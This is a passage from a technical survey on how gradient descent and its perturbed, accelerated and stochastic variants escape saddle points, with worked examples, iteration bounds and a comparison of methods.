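The same behaviour can occur in two dimensions. *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time* (Zuo, 2020) arranges n saddles in the plane like a staircase, so the two coordinates alternate as the escape direction. Each coordinate shrinks only while the other is escaping, so the time spent near each saddle is about L/γ times the time spent near the previous one. These times grow only if L > γ, and the theorem assumes L ≥ 2γ. For starting points in part of the first block, it gives a lower bound of order (L/γ)^n on the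 total time. The function is less smooth than the d-dimensional one because its second derivatives jump.

In Zuo's simulations with nine saddles, plain gradient descent stopped permanently because rounding error eventually put a coordinate exactly on the centre line of its block, where the gradient in that coordinate is zero. Runs with Gaussian noise added at every step reached the minimum quickly.

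### Starts that escape quickly

A run that arrives at a saddle with enough displacement in an unstable direction leaves quickly without any noise. Dixit, Gürbüzbalaban and Bajwa (2020), in *Exit Time Analysis for Approximations of Gradient Descent Trajectories Around Saddle Points*, work out how much is enough. They assume that every Hessian eigenvalue at the saddle is larger than some β > 0 in absolute value. Consider the case of a single negative eigenvalue, with the run starting at distance R from the saddle. Let a_t be the component of its displacement along the escaping direction after t steps. As long as the run stays within distance R, the nonlinear remainder can reduce this component by at most ½ηρR² per step, so

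a_{t+1} ≥ (1 + ηβ)a_t − ½ηρR²

If a₀ is at least ρR²/β, the remainder cancels at most half of the growth. The component then grows by a factor of at least 1 + ½ηβ per step, and the run leaves the ball of radius R within about

ln(β/(ρR)) / ln(1 + ½ηβ)

steps. For β = ρ = 1, η = 0.1 and R = 0.01, a start with just 1% of its displacement along the escaping direction leaves within 95 steps. In two dimensions, about 99.4% of the starting points on the circle meet this condition. It is harder to meet in high dimensions, where a random displacement of length R has a component of only about R/√d along any given direction.

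Dixit and colleagues also derive a more detailed bound, again of order ln(1/R), for functions that are analytic near their saddles. It shows how the exit time depends on the dimension and on the gaps between Hessian eigenvalues, but it applies to first-order approximations of the runs. It also requires the squared share of the displacement in unstable directions to exceed a multiple of R. They call this condition necessary, but a fast exit doesn't require it. When R is small, the simpler argument above guarantees a fast exit for much smaller shares, of order R instead of √R.

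Experiments on phase retrieval, which means recovering a vector from the squares of linear measurements, tested how the starting point affects escape time. Runs that began with a larger unstable share left the neighbourhood of the saddle sooner. With the step size equal to the inverse of the largest curvature, runs left quickly even when this share was very small. With a step size ten times smaller, runs with such small shares took noticeably longer.

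These bounds don't help with the chain of d saddles. The run reaches saddle k + 1 with a component of order (1 − ηL)^(T_k) along the escaping direction, which is far too small after the first few saddles. A random start provides enough displacement at the first saddle, but nothing restores it later. A follow-up paper, *Boundary Conditions for Linear Exit Time Gradient Trajectories Around Saddle Points* (Dixit, Gürbüzbalaban and Bajwa, 2021), modifies the algorithm to deal with this. The modified algorithm checks a curvature condition near each saddle and takes one step that uses second derivatives if the check fails. The paper proves that the time to pass a series of saddles is not exponential in the dimension for functions that grow without limit far from the origin, are analytic near their saddles and have no Hessian eigenvalue close to zero at any stationary point.

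### How typical the slow function is

One of the NIPS referees calls the examples "very special", because the path leads through d adjoining saddle regions before it reaches a minimum. The examples also require the bottom of the valley along x_{k+1} at one saddle to line up exactly with the top of the ridge at the next. Otherwise x_{k+1} moves towards a point slightly off the top of the ridge, and its distance from the top stops shrinking.

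Adding a small linear term bx_{k+1} to f for each later coordinate is enough to break this alignment. The bottom of the valley moves to −b/L and the top of the ridge to b/γ, so they are b(1/L + 1/γ) apart. With L = γ = 1 and b = 5 × 10⁻⁷, the gap is 10⁻⁶. At η = 0.1, growing from 10⁻⁶ to 1 takes about 145 steps, however long the earlier escapes took. Escaping twenty saddles then takes under 3,000 steps instead of 14 million.

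This calculation covers only one kind of change to one function, so it doesn't show that plain gradient descent is fast on slightly randomised versions of every smooth function. Another referee mentions smoothed analysis, which studies average running time under small random changes to the problem, as one of many questions the paper leaves open. The theorem itself is about the worst case, and it rules out any general polynomial-time guarantee for plain gradient descent that assumes only a random start and polynomial smoothness constants.

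The same referee objects that the proof fixes the distribution of starting points first and then chooses a function to defeat it. In practice, someone who got poor results might try a much wider range of starting points, and it is unclear whether gradient descent would still be slow on that function, whose minima all lie outside the starting cube. Du and colleagues expect a similar construction to work with a minimum inside the cube, but they leave this open. They also point out that some non-convex problems don't have this difficulty. For example, when gradient descent computes a matrix square root from a reasonable random start, it stays away from every saddle and converges efficiently.

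## How a small random perturbation makes escape fast

In the chain of saddles that Du and colleagues built, plain gradient descent is slow because it reaches each saddle with almost no displacement along the escape direction. A small random perturbation near the saddle adds displacement in that direction.

In the earlier example, f(x, y) = ½x² − ½y² with η = 0.1, gradient descent from (1, 10⁻¹⁰) needs 242 steps before |y| reaches 1. Suppose the algorithm adds a random vector from a disc of radius 0.01 as soon as the gradient norm falls below 0.01, which happens at step 44. Half of these vectors move y by more than 0.004, after which |y| reaches 1 within 58 more steps. The run therefore has an even chance of escaping within about 102 steps. The chance would be the same from y = 10⁻²⁰, or from y = 0, where plain gradient descent never escapes.

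In 2017, Jin and colleagues proved that a small random perturbation lets gradient descent escape every strict saddle of a smooth function, in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the dimension.

### The algorithm

*Perturbed gradient descent* needs to know the smoothness constants ℓ and ρ, the tolerance ε, an acceptable failure probability δ and an upper bound on Δ = f(x₀) − f*, the initial excess of f over its minimum. From these it computes one logarithmic factor,

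χ = 3 max{ln(dℓΔ/(cε²δ)), 4}

where c is a small absolute constant, and then five settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Step size η | c/ℓ |
| Gradient threshold g | √c · ε/χ² |
| Perturbation radius r | g/ℓ |
| Waiting time T | (χ/c²) · ℓ/√(ρε) |
| Required decrease F | (c/χ³) · √(ε³/ρ) |

Each iteration then goes through three lines:

1. If the gradient norm is at most g and more than T steps have passed since the last perturbation, save the current point and add to it a random vector, uniform on the ball of radius r.
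2. If exactly T steps have passed since the last perturbation and f has fallen by less than F from its value at the saved point, stop and return the saved point.
3. Take an ordinary gradient descent step.

The radius is so small that the perturbation changes the gradient by at most ℓr = g. During the wait the algorithm runs plain gradient descent, so f cannot rise. The algorithm uses the check in line 2 instead of computing a Hessian, because if the saved point had strongly negative curvature, f would very probably have fallen by F. The algorithm returns the saved point instead of the current one because only the saved point has passed both tests.

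The sizes of T and F follow from the curvature. Suppose the lowest curvature at the saved point is −γ, where γ = √(ρε) is the weakest negative curvature the algorithm has to detect. A displacement along the direction of lowest curvature grows by a factor of about e every 1/(ηγ) steps, which is of order ℓ/√(ρε), and T is that time multiplied by χ and a constant. The curvature is sure to stay negative over a distance of γ/ρ. Moving that far lowers f by an amount of order γ(γ/ρ)² = γ³/ρ² = √(ε³/ρ), and F is this amount divided by χ³ and multiplied by c. *Hessian-guided Perturbed Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Escaping Saddle Points* (2025) uses the same scheme to optimise over probability distributions instead of vectors. Its waiting time also scales as 1/γ and its required decrease as γ³, up to logarithms, where γ is again the curvature tolerance.

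### The theorem and its iteration count

The theorem of Jin and colleagues says that for any ε ≤ ℓ²/ρ, the algorithm stops at an approximate local minimum with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of steps of order

(ℓΔ/ε²) · ln⁴(dℓΔ/(ε²δ))

(For larger ε, every point meets the curvature condition, because no curvature is below −ℓ, and −ℓ is then within the tolerance −√(ρε).) The first factor is plain gradient descent's bound for reaching any point with a small gradient, so excluding the saddles adds only the logarithmic factor.

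The bound on the number of steps comes from the average decrease of f per step. While the gradient norm is above g, each step lowers f by at least ½ηg² = c²ε²/(2χ⁴ℓ). A perturbation followed by T steps either ends the run or lowers f by at least F, an average of at least c³ε²/(χ⁴ℓ) per step. These two rates differ only by a constant factor, so progress per step near a saddle is about the same as where the gradient norm is just above g. Since f cannot fall by more than Δ in total, the run ends within about χ⁴ℓΔ/(c³ε²) steps.

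The dimension enters through χ alone, and χ has to be large enough to make failures rare. A failure here means that the algorithm perturbs a point with strongly negative curvature, f doesn't fall by F, and the algorithm stops at a saddle. The proof bounds the probability of this, for each perturbation, by

(dℓ/√(ρε)) · e^(−χ)

A run contains at most χ³√(ρε)Δ/(cε²) perturbations. Multiplying this bound by the failure probability of a single perturbation gives a total failure probability below δ for the χ above. If d becomes ten times larger, χ only has to grow by 3 ln 10 ≈ 7. The factor of 3 is there to absorb the χ³ in the number of perturbations.

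### Earlier bounds that were polynomial in the dimension

Ge, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Escaping From Saddle Points*, had already shown that noise lets gradient descent escape in polynomial time. Their algorithm adds a random vector of length one to the gradient at every step, so each step includes a random displacement of length η. The noise never stops, so even near a minimum the iterates keep moving at a distance of order √η from it, and more accuracy requires a smaller η. The number of steps is of order 1/η², times factors polynomial in d and the problem's other constants.

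Ge and colleagues wanted to solve a problem where saddles are unavoidable. An orthogonal tensor of order four is a four-dimensional array of the form a₁⊗a₁⊗a₁⊗a₁ + … + a_d⊗a_d⊗a_d⊗a_d, where the a_i are perpendicular unit vectors, and the task is to recover these vectors. Reordering the vectors or flipping any of their signs gives another solution, so with ten vectors there are already 2¹⁰ · 10! ≈ 3.7 billion equivalent solutions. This symmetry also creates exponentially many saddles. Ge and colleagues found an objective for this problem whose saddles are all strict, which gave the first algorithm that processes the data one sample at a time and provably succeeds from any starting point.

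Their proof compares a run near a saddle with a second run on the quadratic approximation of f at that saddle. The second run is easy to calculate, and its expected function value falls. As long as neither run has gone far, the two stay close together, so f falls along the first run too. According to Jin and colleagues, earlier analyses like this one work only if the step size and the perturbation shrink polynomially as d grows. They say the number of steps then grows at least as fast as d⁴, and they cite a 2016 result by Kfir Levy in which it grows as d³ for a version of gradient descent that normalises the gradient.

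For a model with a million parameters, d⁴ is 10²⁴, while (ln d)⁴ is about 36,000. But these figures are all upper bounds, so they don't show that the 2015 algorithm is actually that slow.

### The stuck region

The improvement comes from a better estimate of the probability that a perturbation fails. Let x̃ be a point with a small gradient and lowest curvature −γ. The perturbation moves x̃ to a random point in the ball of radius r around it. A point in this ball is *stuck* if T steps of gradient descent starting from it don't lower f enough. The probability of failure is the fraction of the ball's volume that stuck points occupy.

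For the quadratic function ½x² − ½y², the stuck region is a straight strip around the x axis. If we count a run as stuck when |y| is still below 1 after 100 steps, the strip has a half-width of 1.1⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁵ and covers about 0.9% of a disc of radius 0.01. For a quadratic in three dimensions with one direction of negative curvature, the region is a thin flat disc, as Jin and colleagues illustrate in slides for a 2018 talk. When the Hessian varies from point to point, the region bends into a warped pancake, and there is usually no formula for it.

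This region is a thin layer around the part of the centre-stable manifold near the saddle. The set of distant starting points that lead into the layer may be large, but a perturbation at the saddle draws a new random point from the ball shortly before the escape, so only the layer's volume inside the ball matters.

### Two runs from nearby starts

To bound the thickness of the stuck region without knowing its shape, the proof runs gradient descent from two points of the ball and follows the gap between them. Let e₁ be the eigenvector for the lowest curvature −γ. The two starts u₀ and u₀ + we₁ differ only along e₁, by a distance w. Write v_t for the difference between the two runs after t steps. Subtracting one gradient step from the other gives

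v_{t+1} = (I − ηH − ηE_t)v_t

Here H is the Hessian at x̃, and E_t is the difference between H and the average Hessian along the segment joining the two runs. The point x̃ need not be exactly stationary, because a small gradient there shifts both runs by the same vector, which cancels when we subtract one run from the other.

Suppose that both runs stay within a distance S of x̃. The Hessian is ρ-Lipschitz, so E_t has norm at most ρS. Let a_t be the size of the component of v_t along e₁, and b_t the size of the rest. Then

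a_{t+1} ≥ (1 + ηγ)a_t − ηρS‖v_t‖

b_{t+1} ≤ (1 + ηγ)b_t + ηρS‖v_t‖

The second line uses the fact that e₁ is the most unstable direction, so no other component can grow by a factor of more than 1 + ηγ per step. Since b₀ = 0, induction gives b_t ≤ 4ηρSt · a_t as long as 4ηρSt ≤ 1. The gap therefore continues to point mainly along e₁. If S is also small compared with γ/ρ, the error term cancels only part of the growth, and a_t grows by a factor of at least 1 + ½ηγ per step.

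But two points within S of x̃ are at most 2S apart. The gap reaches that size after at most

ln(2S/w)/ln(1 + ½ηγ)

steps, so by then at least one run has moved further than S from x̃. This is the *two-sequence argument*. It doesn't identify the run that leaves, and both may do so.

In the earlier example ½x² − ½y² + x²y with η = 0.1, gradient descent started at (0.1, 0) leaves the saddle, while a run started about 0.0034 directly above that point, on the stable manifold, converges to it. The gap between the two runs grows by a factor of about 1.1 per step and reaches 1 after about 60 steps, because the run from (0.1, 0) moves away from the saddle.

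Errors accumulate with each step, which limits how many steps the argument can use. If the runs need T steps, S can be at most of order 1/(ηρT). When T is of order 1/(ηγ) times a logarithm, this limit is of order γ/ρ divided by the same logarithm. That is only a logarithmic factor smaller than the distance over which the curvature is sure to remain negative.

*Accelerated Gradient Descent Escapes Saddle Points Faster than Gradient Descent* (2017) carries the comparison over to a method with momentum.

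### The volume of a thin band

A run that moves further than S also lowers f enough to count as an escape, as explained below. So two points of the ball that lie on the same line parallel to e₁ and are at least w apart cannot both be stuck. The stuck points on any such line therefore fit into an interval of length w.

This is enough to bound the volume. The lines parallel to e₁ that meet the ball pass through a (d − 1)-dimensional ball of radius r. Each of them contributes a length of at most w, so the volume of the stuck region is at most w times the volume of that smaller ball. Dividing by the volume of the whole ball gives a share of at most

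(w/r) · Γ(d/2 + 1)/(√π · Γ(d/2 + ½)) ≈ (w/r)√(d/2π)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers, and the approximation holds for large d. The square root appears because a random point of the ball typically has a component of only about r/√d along e₁, so a band has to be thinner than that to be easy to miss.

With a million dimensions and w/r = 10⁻⁶, the share is about 0.0004. If that is still too large, running more steps shrinks it quickly. At a growth factor of 1.1 per step, a gap that starts 1,000 times smaller needs only 73 more steps to reach the same size, since ln(1000)/ln(1.1) ≈ 72.5. Those 73 steps make the band 1,000 times thinner and failure 1,000 times less likely. Going from a thousand dimensions to a million multiplies √d by about 32, which takes only about 36 more steps to offset.

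The width of the stuck region has to be measured separately along each vertical line because the region is curved. For example, let f(x, y) = ½‖x‖² − ½y² + ‖x‖²y, where x has 999,999 coordinates and y is the height, and take a ball of radius r = 0.01 around the saddle at the origin. With step size η = 0.1, the starting points from which gradient descent converges to the saddle lie very close to the surface y = ‖x‖²/2.9, which rises from 0 at the centre of the ball to about 0.0034r at its edge. A flat slab that contains this surface has to cover all heights in between. The height of a random point in the ball has a standard deviation of only 0.001r, so such a slab contains nearly half of the ball, however many steps the algorithm runs. The width along each vertical line, however, shrinks with every extra step.

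### A shorter proof that leaving lowers the function

We must still show that a run that leaves the neighborhood of the saddle point has lowered f. The 2017 proof does this with more than a page of estimates. It splits the displacement into a part along the directions of strongly negative curvature and a part along all the others. If f hasn't fallen much, the first part cannot be large, and a separate induction shows that the second part stays small.

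Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues (2019), in *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning*, replaced all of it with one inequality, which they call "improve or localize". A step of gradient descent has length η‖∇f(x_t)‖ and lowers f by at least ½η‖∇f(x_t)‖². So the square of its length is at most 2η times the decrease it produces. Adding up t steps with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

‖x_t − x₀‖ ≤ √(2ηt(f(x₀) − f(x_t)))

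A run that has hardly lowered f cannot have gone far. For example, if 100 steps with η = 0.1 lower f by only 0.0005, the run is within 0.1 of its start. Equivalently, a run that moves a distance S in T steps lowers f by at least S²/(2ηT). For the S and T used in the proof, this bound is of order √(ε³/ρ) divided by the cube of a logarithm, which is the same form as the required decrease F.

The perturbation can raise f by at most r‖∇f(x̃)‖ + ½ℓr². The 2017 proof sets its constants so that an escaping run lowers f by 2.5 units and the perturbation raises it by at most 1.5, for a net decrease of at least one unit. This part of the argument requires a function that decreases at every step. For maps that do not come from gradient descent, the only conclusion that carries over is that one of the two runs must leave.

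The shorter proof also makes the constants easy to follow. It takes η = 1/ℓ and γ = √(ρε), and measures time with a single number ι:

T = ι/(ηγ) and S = γ/(4ρι)

The product ηρST, which bounds the accumulated effect of the changing Hessian, is then exactly ¼. On a quadratic function the gap would grow by a factor of at least 2^ι in T steps, and the changing Hessian removes at most half of that. So the stuck region has a width of at most 4S/2^ι, and increasing ι by one roughly halves it. With the perturbation radius used in this proof, the probability that a perturbation fails is at most

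256 · ι² · 2^(−ι) · √d · ℓ/√(ρε)

Suppose ℓ/√(ρε) = 100 and a failure rate of one in a thousand is acceptable. In a thousand dimensions this requires ι = 41, and in a million dimensions ι = 46.

The bound on the total number of steps is 400ι⁴ · ℓΔ/ε², so the extra dimensions raise it by less than 60%. But at ι = 46, the factor 400ι⁴ is about 1.8 billion. The theorem describes how the running time grows with the dimension, but its constants are far too large to predict how long an actual run will take.

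This version of the algorithm perturbs and waits as before but has no stopping rule. By the theorem, at least half of its iterates are approximate local minima. Each escape lowers f so much that escapes can't happen often, so the waiting periods after perturbations take up at most a quarter of the steps. Steps with a gradient norm above ε also lower f too much to be frequent, and they take up at most another quarter. The remaining iterates have a small gradient and no strongly negative curvature.

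### Noise at every step

In 2019, Jin and colleagues also analysed a simpler algorithm that has no thresholds or waiting times. It adds Gaussian noise, with a typical length of order ε, to the gradient at every step. It visits an approximate local minimum within the same number of steps, of order ℓΔ/ε² up to powers of logarithms. The proof also works for non-Gaussian noise, as long as very large values are rare and the variance in every direction has a positive lower bound. The second condition matters because the algorithm doesn't compute which direction leads away from the saddle.

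Comparing two nearby starts is no longer enough, since new noise arrives at every step. The proof instead starts both runs at the same point and gives them the same noise, except with opposite signs along e₁. The difference between the runs then consists of accumulated noise along e₁, which the negative curvature amplifies, plus error terms that the proof shows are smaller. With probability nearly 2/3, this difference becomes too large for both runs to have stayed near the saddle.

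Gaussian noise is symmetric, so each run on its own is an ordinary run of the algorithm, and the two have the same chance of escaping. The probability that at least one escapes is nearly 2/3, so each must escape with a probability of nearly 1/3. The first algorithm escapes with near-certainty, but this one has another chance in every later period of T steps, and f is very unlikely to rise in any one period by more than a tenth of the amount it falls in an escape.

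The noise is so weak that the algorithm remains a local search. Stronger noise can in principle let a method explore the whole space and cross from one valley to another, but at the noise level used here, that would take a number of steps exponential in d in the worst case. The algorithm leaves saddles quickly and then stays in whichever valley it reaches, which may not contain the global minimum.

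### Matrix factorisation

For problems where every local minimum is global, leaving the saddles is enough. Jin and colleagues work this out for a symmetric d × d matrix M with k positive eigenvalues σ₁ ≥ … ≥ σ_k, the rest being zero. The task is to find a d × k matrix U that minimises

f(U) = ½‖UUᵀ − M‖²

They show that every U satisfies at least one of three conditions:

- the gradient norm is at least σ_k^(3/2)/24;
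- the curvature in some direction is −σ_k/3 or lower;
- U is within √σ_k/3 of a global minimum.

If the tolerance ε is small enough, an approximate local minimum cannot satisfy either of the first two conditions, so the algorithm can only stop near a global minimum.

The theorem doesn't apply directly, because f is a degree-four polynomial with unbounded curvature. But the largest singular value of U never exceeds √Γ during the run, where √Γ is twice the larger of 3√σ₁ and the largest singular value of the starting matrix. A gradient step shrinks U when it is large, and the perturbations are too small and too rare to undo this. Within that region, ℓ = 8Γ and ρ = 12√Γ are valid constants. The tolerance must satisfy √(ρε) ≤ σ_k/3, which allows ε = σ_k²/(108√Γ). Since Δ is at most kΓ²/2, the count ℓΔ/ε² is of order k(Γ/σ_k)⁴.

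The run may start at U = 0, which is an exact saddle that plain gradient descent would never leave. Then Γ is 36σ₁. With κ = σ₁/σ_k, the total number of steps to come within a distance ε′ of a global minimum is of order

kκ⁴ ln⁴(dκ/δ) + κ ln(σ_k/ε′)

The second term accounts for a final phase of plain gradient descent with step size 1/(10σ₁), which begins once the run is near a global minimum. Each step then multiplies the squared distance to the nearest global minimum by at most 1 − 1/(15κ), so extra accuracy takes few additional steps.

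The first term is much less favourable, because κ⁴ is 10,000 when the largest eigenvalue is only ten times the smallest positive one. Jin and colleagues suspect that the fourth power comes from using one value of ρ for the whole region, and that an analysis specific to matrix factorisation could reduce it. The settings also depend on σ₁ and σ_k, which a user may not know before solving the problem.

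### Whether the logarithm can be removed

Finding the leading eigenvector of a matrix is a special case of this problem, and it suggests why some dependence on d is unavoidable. A random starting vector of length one has a component of about 1/√d along the leading eigenvector. If each step multiplies that component's share of the vector by a fixed growth factor, the component becomes large after about ½ ln d/ln(growth factor) steps. For this reason, Jin and colleagues expected that at least one factor of log d must remain, but they left the proof open. *On the Gap Between Strict-Saddles and True Convexity* (2017) proves a lower bound of order log d for approximating the leading eigenvector.

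The theorem for perturbed gradient descent has four such factors. One comes from the waiting time T, which is the same growth time as in the eigenvector example. The other three come from the required decrease F, which the proof shrinks by a factor of χ³ to keep both runs in a region where the Hessian is nearly constant.

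## Faster methods, noisy gradients and the limits on both

Later work has reduced the power of 1/ε and the number of logarithms in the bound for perturbed gradient descent. It has also extended the guarantee to gradients estimated from random samples of data, as in most machine learning training. Lower bounds show how much more improvement is possible.

### Momentum

Accelerated gradient descent, which Yurii Nesterov introduced in 1983, gives the iterate a velocity v. Each step first moves along the velocity and then follows the gradient at the point it has reached:

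y_t = x_t + (1 − θ)v_t

x_{t+1} = y_t − η∇f(y_t)

v_{t+1} = x_{t+1} − x_t

The number θ acts as friction, and θ = 1 gives plain gradient descent. Near a saddle, the multiplier along a direction of curvature −γ settles at 1 + m, instead of the 1 + ηγ of plain gradient descent, where m² + θm ≈ ηγ if ηγ is much smaller than θ and θ is small. With low enough friction, m is of order √(ηγ), which is much larger than ηγ. For ηγ = 0.000025 and θ = 0.0025, growth by a factor of ten billion takes about 6,000 steps instead of 921,000.

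Momentum can carry the iterate uphill, so f no longer falls at every step and the accounting from the previous section fails. *Accelerated Gradient Descent Escapes Saddle Points Faster than Gradient Descent* replaces f with an energy:

E_t = f(x_t) + ‖v_t‖²/(2η)

This resembles the total energy of a ball rolling with friction. It falls at every step unless f bends downwards too strongly between x_t and y_t. The algorithm checks for this by testing whether f(x_t) lies below the tangent plane at y_t by at least ⅛√(ρε)‖x_t − y_t‖². If so, it takes a special step that uses the negative curvature:

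- if the speed ‖v_t‖ is at least √(ε/ρ)/16, it stays at x_t and sets the velocity to zero, which removes the second term of the energy;
- if the speed is lower, it tries the two points at distance √(ε/ρ)/16 from x_t, forwards and backwards along v_t, moves to the one where f is lower, and sets the velocity to zero.

The energy falls in both cases. The algorithm still adds a small random displacement when the gradient is small, and the two-sequence argument then compares two accelerated runs that start with the same velocity. With high probability, the algorithm visits an approximate local minimum within a number of steps of order

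(√ℓ · ρ^(1/4) · Δ/ε^(7/4)) · ln⁶(dℓΔ/(ρεδ))

Apart from the logarithms, this improves on perturbed gradient descent by a factor of √κ, where κ = ℓ/√(ρε). But the two extra logarithmic factors can cancel the gain. For a million parameters, with ε = 10⁻⁴, δ = 0.01 and the other constants equal to 1, √κ is 10, while the product of the two extra factors is about 760.

### Fewer logarithms

Perturbed gradient descent uses the growing displacement both to find the direction of negative curvature and to move the iterate along it. Doing both at once produces the three logarithms in the required decrease of f. Zhang and Li (2021) separate the two steps in *Escape saddle points by a simple gradient-descent based algorithm*.

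Their search for the direction relies on the fact that gradients at two nearby points reveal how the Hessian H acts on the vector between them. For a unit vector u and a small distance r,

(∇f(x̃ + ru) − ∇f(x̃))/r ≈ Hu

with an error of at most ρr. The search starts from a random u, repeatedly replaces it with u − Hu/ℓ, and rescales the result to length one. The component with the lowest curvature grows fastest, as it does in gradient descent. But because of the rescaling, the gradient is always measured at distance r from x̃, however long the search runs. After a number of steps of order (ℓ/√(ρε)) log d, the curvature along u is very probably −√(ρε)/4 or lower.

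The algorithm then moves a distance of ¼√(ε/ρ) along u or −u, whichever gives the lower value of f. This lowers f by at least √(ε³/ρ)/384. That bound contains no logarithm, so the only factor of log d comes from the search. Zhang and Li also speed up the search with momentum, which brings the total to order log d/ε^(7/4), ignoring logarithms of 1/ε. Earlier methods had reached this rate, but they used nested loops and had more settings to tune.

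Zhang and Li compared their search with perturbed gradient descent on f(x₁, x₂) = x₁⁴/16 − x₁²/2 + 9x₂²/8, which has a saddle at the origin and falls by at most 1 from there. They ran each method 300 times. After 30 steps of their search, more than 95% of the runs had lowered f by more than 0.9. With perturbed gradient descent, fewer than 60% had done so after 90 steps. The test function has only two dimensions, so these results don't show how the methods scale with d.

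### Gradients estimated from samples

In machine learning, f is usually an average over many training examples. *Stochastic gradient descent* saves time by computing the gradient on one random example or a small random batch. This estimate is correct on average but has a random error of typical size σ.

Because of the error, the algorithm must take smaller steps. Where the gradient norm is ε, a step of size η lowers f by about ηε², but the error can raise it by up to about ½ℓη²σ². The algorithm therefore makes progress only if η is of order ε²/(ℓσ²) or less. Each step then lowers f by order ε⁴/(ℓσ²), so even reaching a small gradient takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps.

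Jin and colleagues showed in 2019 that adding Gaussian noise to every stochastic gradient makes the method avoid saddles too. Up to logarithms, it visits an approximate local minimum within (ℓΔ/ε²) · N steps, where

N = 1 + min{σ²/ε² + ℓ̃²/(ℓ√(ρε)), dσ²/ε²}

Here ℓ̃ is a Lipschitz constant for each example's gradient. If such a constant exists, the number of steps is of order 1/ε⁴ for small ε, the same as for reaching a small gradient. Otherwise it is of order d/ε⁴. The constant seems to matter because the two-sequence argument compares two nearby runs that use the same examples. If each example's gradient is Lipschitz, the difference between the runs' errors stays proportional to the gap between the runs. If not, the errors can differ by as much as σ even when the gap is tiny.

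Stochastic gradients are already random, so the added noise may be unnecessary. In *Escaping Saddles with Stochastic Gradients*, Daneshmand, Kohler and colleagues (2018) assume that the squared component of the stochastic gradient along the direction of lowest curvature averages at least some constant ω > 0 at every point. Under this assumption, plain stochastic gradient descent reaches a point with gradient norm at most ε and no curvature below −ε in O(1/ε¹⁰) steps, up to logarithms of 1/ε. The dimension does not appear in this bound.

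They proved the assumption for a problem of learning half-spaces (classifying points by which side of a plane they lie on). In experiments on neural networks, the component along the most negative direction did not shrink as the networks became wider or deeper, whereas for noise spread evenly over all directions this component shrinks like 1/d. Jin and colleagues object that ω generally scales as 1/d as well. For the curvature tolerance √(ρε), they restate the rate as 1/(ω⁴ε⁵), which becomes d⁴/ε⁵ when ω scales as 1/d.

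*Sharp Analysis for Nonconvex SGD Escaping from Saddle Points* (Fang, Lin and Zhang, 2019) reduced the number of stochastic gradients needed to 1/ε^3.5, using ordinary stochastic gradient steps and a new stopping rule. Its assumption about the noise comes directly from the thin stuck region in the proof for perturbed gradient descent. A set is narrow along a direction if moving σ/(4√d) or further along that direction from any point in the set leaves it. The noise is *dispersive* if it lands in any given narrow set with probability at most ¼. Gaussian noise is dispersive, and adding independent Gaussian noise of suitable size makes any other noise dispersive.

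The algorithm uses a step size of order ε^1.5, larger than the usual ε², and checks whether its iterates stay within a ball of radius of order √ε around a reference point. If an iterate leaves the ball, it becomes the new reference point. If the iterates stay inside for on the order of 1/ε² steps, the algorithm stops and returns their average.

Averaging permits the larger steps. Over 1/ε² steps, the average error shrinks to order ε. If the run stays in the ball, the average gradient must also be of order ε, because a larger one would have carried the run out of the ball. The Hessian barely changes inside the ball, so the gradient at the average point is close to the average gradient. Each time the run leaves the ball, f falls by order ε^1.5, so there are at most about 1/ε^1.5 rounds of 1/ε² steps each.

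The table lists the number of gradients each method needs to find an approximate local minimum, leaving out logarithms of 1/ε and all constants other than d. All the methods assume that f has a Lipschitz gradient and Hessian.

| Method | Further assumptions | Gradients needed |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed gradient descent | exact gradients | ε⁻² log⁴ d |
| Perturbed accelerated descent | exact gradients | ε^(−7/4) log⁶ d |
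| Accelerated descent with curvature search (Zhang and Li) | exact gradients | ε^(−7/4) log d |
| Perturbed stochastic descent (Jin and colleagues) | Lipschitz gradient for each example | ε⁻⁴, times powers of log d |
| Perturbed stochastic descent (Jin and colleagues) | no Lipschitz condition on examples | dε⁻⁴, times powers of log d |
| Stochastic descent with curvature search (Zhang and Li) | Lipschitz gradient for each example | ε⁻⁴ log² d |
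| Stochastic descent with averaging (Fang and colleagues) | Lipschitz gradient for each example, dispersive noise | ε^(−3.5), times powers of log d |
| Plain stochastic descent (Daneshmand and colleagues) | noise of at least ω along the lowest curvature, bounded stochastic gradients | ε⁻¹⁰ for curvature tolerance ε |

Methods with *variance reduction* reuse earlier gradients to make the current estimate more accurate. They need only about 1/ε³ gradients but have nested loops. Fang and colleagues believe that methods without variance reduction need at least 1/ε^3.5 gradients, but they do not prove it.

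Noise also helps when several computers share the work. *Convergence Analysis of Noisy Distributed Gradient Descent for Non-convex Optimization* (Qin, Cantoni and Pu, 2025) studies a network in which each computer knows only its own part of f and averages its current point with its neighbours' points. Adding noise on each computer moves the points away from saddles, but also away from each other. Under additional conditions on f near its minima, every computer still ends up within a distance of order √η of a local minimum, and the number of steps does not grow exponentially with the dimension.

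### Saddles where the noise vanishes

The assumptions about noise fail at some saddles that are common in neural networks. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024) distinguish two types of saddle in *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*. At a *Type-I saddle*, the gradient is zero on average but varies from example to example, so the noise keeps pushing the iterate off the saddle. At a *Type-II saddle*, every example's gradient is zero along all directions of negative or zero curvature. An iterate exactly on the saddle therefore gets no push in any escape direction, and near the saddle the noise is proportional to the distance from it.

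Symmetry produces many Type-II saddles. Suppose two hidden neurons of a network have identical weights. Swapping them changes nothing, so every example gives both neurons the same gradient. Training then keeps them identical, even when making them different would lower the loss.

Noise of this kind can make a strict saddle attractive. Let θ now be the distance from the saddle along a single direction, in which example i has curvature h_i. Each step multiplies θ by |1 − ηh_i| for a random i, which adds an independent random term, ln|1 − ηh_i|, to ln θ. Ziyin and colleagues show that θ converges to zero in probability exactly when the average of this term is negative.

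For example, suppose the curvature h is −1.2 or 1 with equal probability. The average curvature is −0.1, so gradient descent on the full average leaves the saddle at any step size. With η = 0.5, each stochastic step multiplies the distance from the saddle by 1.6 or 0.5. The product of these multipliers is 0.8, so in a typical run the distance shrinks by about 11% per step. With η = 0.1, the multipliers are 1.12 and 0.9. Their product is 1.008, so a typical run slowly escapes.

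For small step sizes, the saddle attracts stochastic gradient descent when

η > 2 · (−E[h])/E[h²]

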